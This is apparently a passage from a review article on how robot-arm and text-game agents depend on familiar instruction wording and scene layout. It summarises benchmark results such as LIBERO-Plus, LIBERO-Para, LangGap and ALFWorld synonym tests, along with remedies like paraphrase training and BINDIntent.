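Szot and colleagues had already tested the two questions separately in 2023 with LLaRP, an agent that adds small trained networks to a frozen language model. Some of their new household instructions reworded familiar tasks, and others required new behaviour.

### Success with gibberish

*Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on simulated tabletop tasks. The instructions mix words and pictures, as in "put the … on the …" with a picture of an object in each gap. The table gives success rates for one of the models, which receives its surroundings as a list of objects.

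| Change at test time | New object positions (%) | New objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 77.4 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 77.4 | 70.8 |
| Words replaced by random characters | 50.8 | 39.9 |
| Whole instruction removed | 52.4 | 40.6 |
| Objects listed in random order | 40.9 | 33.3 |

The next two rows make the paraphrase result less impressive. Random characters contain no information about the task, so the model must get that information elsewhere. The pictures, which Parekh and colleagues left in place, could account for some of the success with gibberish but not for the 52.4% with no instruction.

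The last row suggests that the model's performance held up without the instruction because the model relied on the order of the simulator's object list. The list normally gives the container first, the object to move second, and irrelevant objects after that, so a model can learn to move the second object to the first without reading the instruction. When the researchers shuffled the list, which should make no difference to a model that follows instructions, success halved.

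Some of the success without instructions also came from trial and error, since the models had time to correct mistakes. Another of the four models succeeded in 30.9% of episodes without an instruction, but in only 7.0% when its first attempt had to be right. The first model still succeeded in 45.2% under that rule.

### LIBERO and its altered versions

LIBERO, the most widely used simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, is an extreme case of testing in seen environments. It has four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that the test reuses the training scenes and instructions, with only tiny changes in the objects' positions. A model could therefore score highly by repeating memorised movements. By contrast, even the validation-seen episodes of Room-to-Room have new instructions and routes.

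Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the background. Models that normally succeed more than 90% of the time fell to 0% under some of these changes. OpenVLA and π0 always failed when the target object moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, and π0.5 always failed beyond about 0.4. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the spot where the bottle had been. It also made its usual movement when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on as separate tasks, but failed when told to do both in one instruction.

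*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to the same benchmark and tested ten models. The table shows success rates in per cent for four models and four of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA with an additional camera on the robot's wrist.

| Model | Original | Reworded instruction | Camera moved | New starting pose | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
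| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 71.8 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

Across the ten models, rewording lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. Fei and colleagues suspected that the models were not using the instruction, so they left it blank. OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well without it on the Object suite and clearly worse only on the Long suite. They then changed the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually still reached for the soup.

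They also considered whether the model might rely on a few keywords, a form of word-level overfitting. They thought this unlikely because OpenVLA-OFT's performance dropped little even when a rewrite replaced the keywords, turning "plate" into "the flat surface used for holding food". But that argument only applies to tasks in which the model needs the instruction.

### How much of a score depends on the instruction?

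*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows that two seemingly conflicting findings about language can both be right, depending on the model and the suite. Zhou and colleagues report that models are severely sensitive to slight rewording, while Fei and colleagues report that models largely ignore instructions.

Their test gives the model the instruction for a different task from the same suite, but still counts success on the original task. This is better than a blank instruction, because a blank is unlike anything in training and may confuse a model for that reason alone. If $s_{\text{correct}}$ and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the success rates with the correct and the wrong instruction, then

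$$\text{language share}=\frac{s_{\text{correct}}-s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{correct}}}$$

is the fraction of the model's success that requires reading the instruction. It may be somewhat too high, since a wrong instruction can also mislead. On Spatial, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the right instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, a share of 97%.

OpenVLA's share was at least 97% on every suite. OpenVLA-OFT's share was 2% on Object, where it found the right item 96% of the time even when told the wrong name, because each scene had been paired with only one task. Its share was 100% on Goal, where all ten tasks take place in the same scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. π0.5 had shares of 27% on Spatial, 67% on Object, 100% on Goal and 39% on Long.

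A paraphrase that is no more misleading than another task's instruction cannot reduce success by more than the share the instruction contributes. A model with 98% success and a share of 2% can therefore lose only about 2 points, however poorly it understands English. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 had a clear loss only on Goal, of 10.4 and 7.2 points, while OpenVLA lost 36.8 points there and 38.0 on Spatial. The two stronger models evidently use the instruction when the task requires it, and then follow most rewordings.

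*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for a version of π0. The model still succeeded in 96.2% of Object episodes when every instruction was replaced by a command such as "do something", but in only 5.4% of Goal episodes. Averaging over the four suites hides this difference. In *RoboSeed* (2026), for example, the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 83.9% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with reworded instructions, but these tasks come from all four suites, so the model may have been able to identify many of them from the scene alone.

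### Sentences and object names

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a paraphrase benchmark that varies the wording of the action and the names of the objects separately. It uses the Goal tasks, so a model cannot pass by ignoring language. Seven models lost between 22 and 52 points. OpenVLA-OFT lost about 33, three times as much as with the paraphrases that Li and colleagues used on the same suite. Those paraphrases kept every reference to an object, which probably explains the difference, since most of the loss on LIBERO-Para comes from changes to object names.

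Sentence structure matters too, at least for a weaker model. Li and colleagues sorted their rewordings of the Spatial instructions by type. OpenVLA's score fell by 14.8 points with replaced words, 28.8 with typing errors and unusual capitals, and 48.0 with restructured sentences. OpenVLA's underlying seven-billion-parameter language model can handle such sentences easily as text, but the version they tested had been fine-tuned on only ten instruction strings.

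A comparison in *CoBoVLA* (2026) shows that more recent models do better on LIBERO-Para. GSR retrains the action-producing part of π0.5 on a separately extracted description of the task, and CoBoVLA uses discrete codes to separate language from action.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training wording (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoBoVLA | 0.25 | 91.4 | 81.1 | 10.3 |
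| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 | 98.8 | 76.0 | 22.8 |
| π0.5 with GSR | 3.6 | 91.0 | 75.6 | 15.4 |
| ParaVLA | 0.33 | 92.0 | 72.5 | 19.5 |
| π0.5 | 3.3 | 97.6 | 71.4 | 26.2 |

The smallest model has the best result, so size is not the only thing that helps. The comparison is a little uneven, because CoBoVLA attempted each paraphrase once and the other models attempted each one five times. A model could also do well here by matching every new sentence to one of ten known tasks, which doesn't require fully understanding the sentence.

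A model that is robust to changes in the scene isn't necessarily robust to changes in wording. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para. Scene changes also remain a serious problem. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), which mostly changes things other than wording, reports success rates of 79% to 97% under normal conditions and 40% to 63% under altered ones. Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most.

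### New meanings in a familiar scene

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) tested π0.5 on 59 new tasks in familiar LIBERO scenes. Each new task starts with exactly the same arrangement of objects as an original task, and they checked in the simulator that it could be completed.

| What the instruction changes | Tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original tasks) | 40 | 93.8 |
| Which kind of object to move | 38 | 29.3 |
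| Where to put it | 13 | 0.0 |
| Which of two similar objects, by its position | 5 | 11.0 |
| Open or close a drawer instead | 3 | 31.7 |

In 260 episodes with a new destination, π0.5 never put the object there. Success rates with a new object ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks. Hou and Zhao attribute this variation to some of the new instructions resembling those used in training.

This is compatible with the finding that π0.5 depends entirely on its instruction in the Goal suite, because every Goal instruction names a task the model was trained on in that scene. π0.5 can use a sentence to choose among movements it has learned, but it has trouble using one to put together a new movement. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 usually reached for an object's old location.

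A model may fail a LangGap task even when it has interpreted the instruction correctly. For example, it may identify the stove as the place for the bowl but be unable to make the movement because it was never trained to do so from that position. Recording where the arm goes would help distinguish this kind of failure from a misunderstood instruction, as it did for the tomato sauce. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* reports results that are hard to interpret for the same reason. π0.5 ranked first among the models tested on new combinations of familiar elements, with 64.0% on spatial combinations but only 21.2% on task combinations.

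### Which remedies work for robot arms?

One cheap idea is to reword the instruction several times, ask the model for an action each time, and carry out the action closest to all the others. Language models often answer better after a vote of this kind. Li and colleagues explain why it fails here. Write the action for wording $k$ as the correct action $a^{*}$ plus a systematic error $b_k$ and a random error $\varepsilon_k$. For the average $\bar A$ of $K$ such actions, the expected squared error is

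$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\bar A-a^{*}\rVert^2=\Big\lVert\frac1K\sum_k b_k\Big\rVert^2+\frac1{K^2}\sum_k\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_k\rVert^2$$

Suppose every paraphrase pushes the arm 2 cm to the left of where it should go, and the random error has a variance of 4 cm². The expected squared error is 4 + 4 = 8 cm² with one paraphrase and 4 + 1 = 5 cm² when the arm's position is averaged over four. Averaging over more paraphrases reduces only the variance, because the unfamiliar wordings all share the 2 cm error.

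OpenVLA's results on Spatial fit this account. It succeeded in 85.6% of episodes with the training instruction, 47.6% with one paraphrase, and 53.2% with a vote among three paraphrases. Choosing the paraphrase the model was most confident about gave 57.6%.

Training on paraphrases worked much better. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA for another 2,000 steps on its original demonstrations, replacing the ten instructions with 210 rewordings. A control model got the same extra training with the original wording.

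| Version | Training wording (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Withheld paraphrases (%) | Wrong instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |
| Control | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | – |

The control shows that the varied wording, not the additional training, made the model robust. When given the wrong instruction, the model still almost never completed the scene's original task (last column), so it had not become robust by ignoring instructions. It was also robust to paraphrases in a politer, chattier style that it had not been trained on. The same recipe on Goal reduced OpenVLA's loss from 36.8 to 4.0 points.

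This is good evidence that dependence on familiar sentences comes from the narrow training data, and that about an hour of training can remove it. However, a language model wrote all the paraphrases, and one of the researchers judged that about a third of those used in the tests changed the task, although excluding those paraphrases made little difference to the losses. The paraphrases also kept the original references to objects, so the experiment does not show that the method would fix the larger losses that new object names cause.

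Fei and colleagues broadened the training data with more than 20,000 demonstrations that varied the scene as well as the wording. Overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Most of the gain came from camera changes, where success rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with reworded instructions rose only from 81.0% to 85.8%. Success from new starting poses, which the extra data did not include, reached only 30.3%.

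Extra training data helps less with new meanings. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on a single new task from 3.75% to 90% by training it on that task, but this only shows that it can learn the task. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new tasks from 0% to 28%. When the training set also included the other original tasks, success on the five new tasks reached only 4%. After training on 16 new tasks and all 40 original ones, π0.5 succeeded in 27.5% of episodes on the new tasks, up from 26.2%, a difference of about one episode in 80. Its success on the original tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%.

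Another approach strengthens the influence of the instruction without retraining the model. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) proposes computing the action with and without the instruction, then amplifying the difference. If the arm would move 1 cm to the left without the instruction and 3 cm with it, doubling the 2 cm difference gives a movement of 5 cm. The paper reports gains on a benchmark of alternative tasks in familiar scenes. The method should help most when the scene outweighs an instruction that the model has otherwise understood. But if the word "soup" triggers a movement to the soup's old position, amplification could strengthen that response. Zhang and colleagues therefore amplify only the influence that passes through the image, and suppress the direct link from words to movement.

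### Prompt overfitting in text worlds

Language-model agents can depend on the layout of their input as well as its wording. *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (Aissi, Romac and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "prompt overfitting" to mean that an agent earns significantly more reward with the prompt format it trained on than with another format containing the same information.

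Researchers trained small language models by reinforcement learning in two text environments: BabyAI-Text, where the agent moves through a grid, and a set of household tasks. At each step the agent receives its goal, the possible actions, what it observes and what it is carrying. They presented this information in four formats. The first puts each item on its own line, the second changes the order of the items, the third adds tags like those of a web page, and the fourth is ordinary prose.

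Two models trained on the first format succeeded in more than 90% of household tasks, compared with at most 45% before training. Switching to prose lowered success by more than 30%. In BabyAI-Text, adding the tags had a similar effect. Larger models, with up to seven billion parameters, showed the same trend.

To see why, Aissi and colleagues compared the vectors a model uses to represent its inputs. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the smallest model, two different situations in the same format had a similarity of 0.99, while the same situation in two different formats had a similarity of only 0.38. The model's representation reflected the format far more than the content. Training on all four formats made the agent's success more even across them but left these similarities almost unchanged.

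Their remedy adds a second loss during training. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the squared distance between the vectors for one situation in two formats, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the squared distance between two situations in one format. The loss is

$$\max(d_{\text{same}}-d_{\text{other}}+1,\;0)$$

With $d_{\text{same}}=3$ and $d_{\text{other}}=0.5$, the loss is 3.5. It reaches zero once the distance between different situations ($d_{\text{other}}$) exceeds the distance between different formats of the same situation ($d_{\text{same}}$) by at least 1. The agent still acts only on prompts in the first format, and the other formats are used only to compute this loss.

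In the smallest model, the similarity between formats rose from 0.38 to 0.81. The researchers then tested all the agents on household tasks in a fifth format that none had trained on.

| Model | Trained on four formats (%) | Trained on one format with the second loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 78 million parameters | 77 | 92 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million parameters | 80 | 86 |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 66 | 76 |

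The remedy was less reliable in BabyAI-Text, where one model did slightly worse with it and another still did poorly with prose. All five formats describe the same tasks, so these results cover unfamiliar presentation, not new goals or new names for things.

### Synonyms in ALFWorld

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests object names in ALFWorld, where goals normally come from fixed templates such as "put a book in sidetable". It turns 226 goals into 6,554 paraphrases. All come from the seen split, so the rooms are familiar and only the wording is new. The results therefore do not show whether new wording harms performance more in an unseen room.

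The table shows some of their success rates. GiGPO and StraTA are reinforcement-learning methods that start from the language model Qwen2.5-7B, and the other agents had no training on ALFWorld. The paraphrases in the first column of figures may reword the request but keep the object names. Those in the second column add a detail, such as "hardcover book", and those in the third use a synonym, such as "novel". The last column is the third figure divided by the first.

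| Agent | Name kept (%) | Detail added (%) | Synonym (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 7B | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 | 0.14 |
| StraTA, 7B | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 36.3 | 5.9 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.5 | 72.9 | 31.7 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-3, 24B | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |

The trained agents still perform well when the request is reworded but the object's name stays the same. Rewording lowered GiGPO's success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, from 95.8% with the original templates to 89.2%. Replacing the object's name with a synonym reduced the rate to nearly zero.

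The agents do know the synonyms. When Kim and colleagues showed them a list of all ALFWorld's object labels and asked which one a synonym referred to, the 7B models chose correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing. Training had barely changed this knowledge. Pretraining has thus solved the first Room-to-Room agent's problem with rare words. But the trained agents often failed to use this knowledge when acting. When they saw the target, they picked it up over 90% of the time if the instruction used its original name, but only 20% to 56% of the time if it used a synonym.

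Kim and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited view of its surroundings. An agent that is looking for a "novel" and finds a "book" does not know whether something labelled "novel" is in an unopened drawer. This must be part of the explanation, but the two larger models face the same uncertainty and keep far more of their success. The ratios also suggest that reinforcement learning did not create the weakness, since Qwen2.5-7B had it to about the same degree before any training on ALFWorld. Training greatly raised success with familiar names but did little for synonyms. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and those may handle synonyms better still.

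The proposed remedy, BINDIntent, translates the instruction into familiar words while the agent works. It finds the observed object whose name is closest in meaning to the user's word, and estimates the probability $p$ that an object in an unopened place would be a worse match. With $k$ places left to open, the probability that the current match remains the best is $p^{k}$. If $p$ is 0.9, this is 0.35 with ten places left and 0.81 with two. As this probability rises, the program becomes more likely to replace the user's word with the object's name in the agent's instruction, for example "novel" with "book".

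Without retraining, this raised GiGPO's success with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6%. A version that immediately chose the closest object, rather than waiting, reached only 41.9% with synonyms. It also lowered success with the original names from 89.2% to 62.5%, because it often replaced a correct name before the agent had found the object. In a second text environment, ScienceWorld, BINDIntent raised four other agents' scores on synonyms by 7 to 10 points. The agents still depend on familiar names, and the method only ensures that they receive them.
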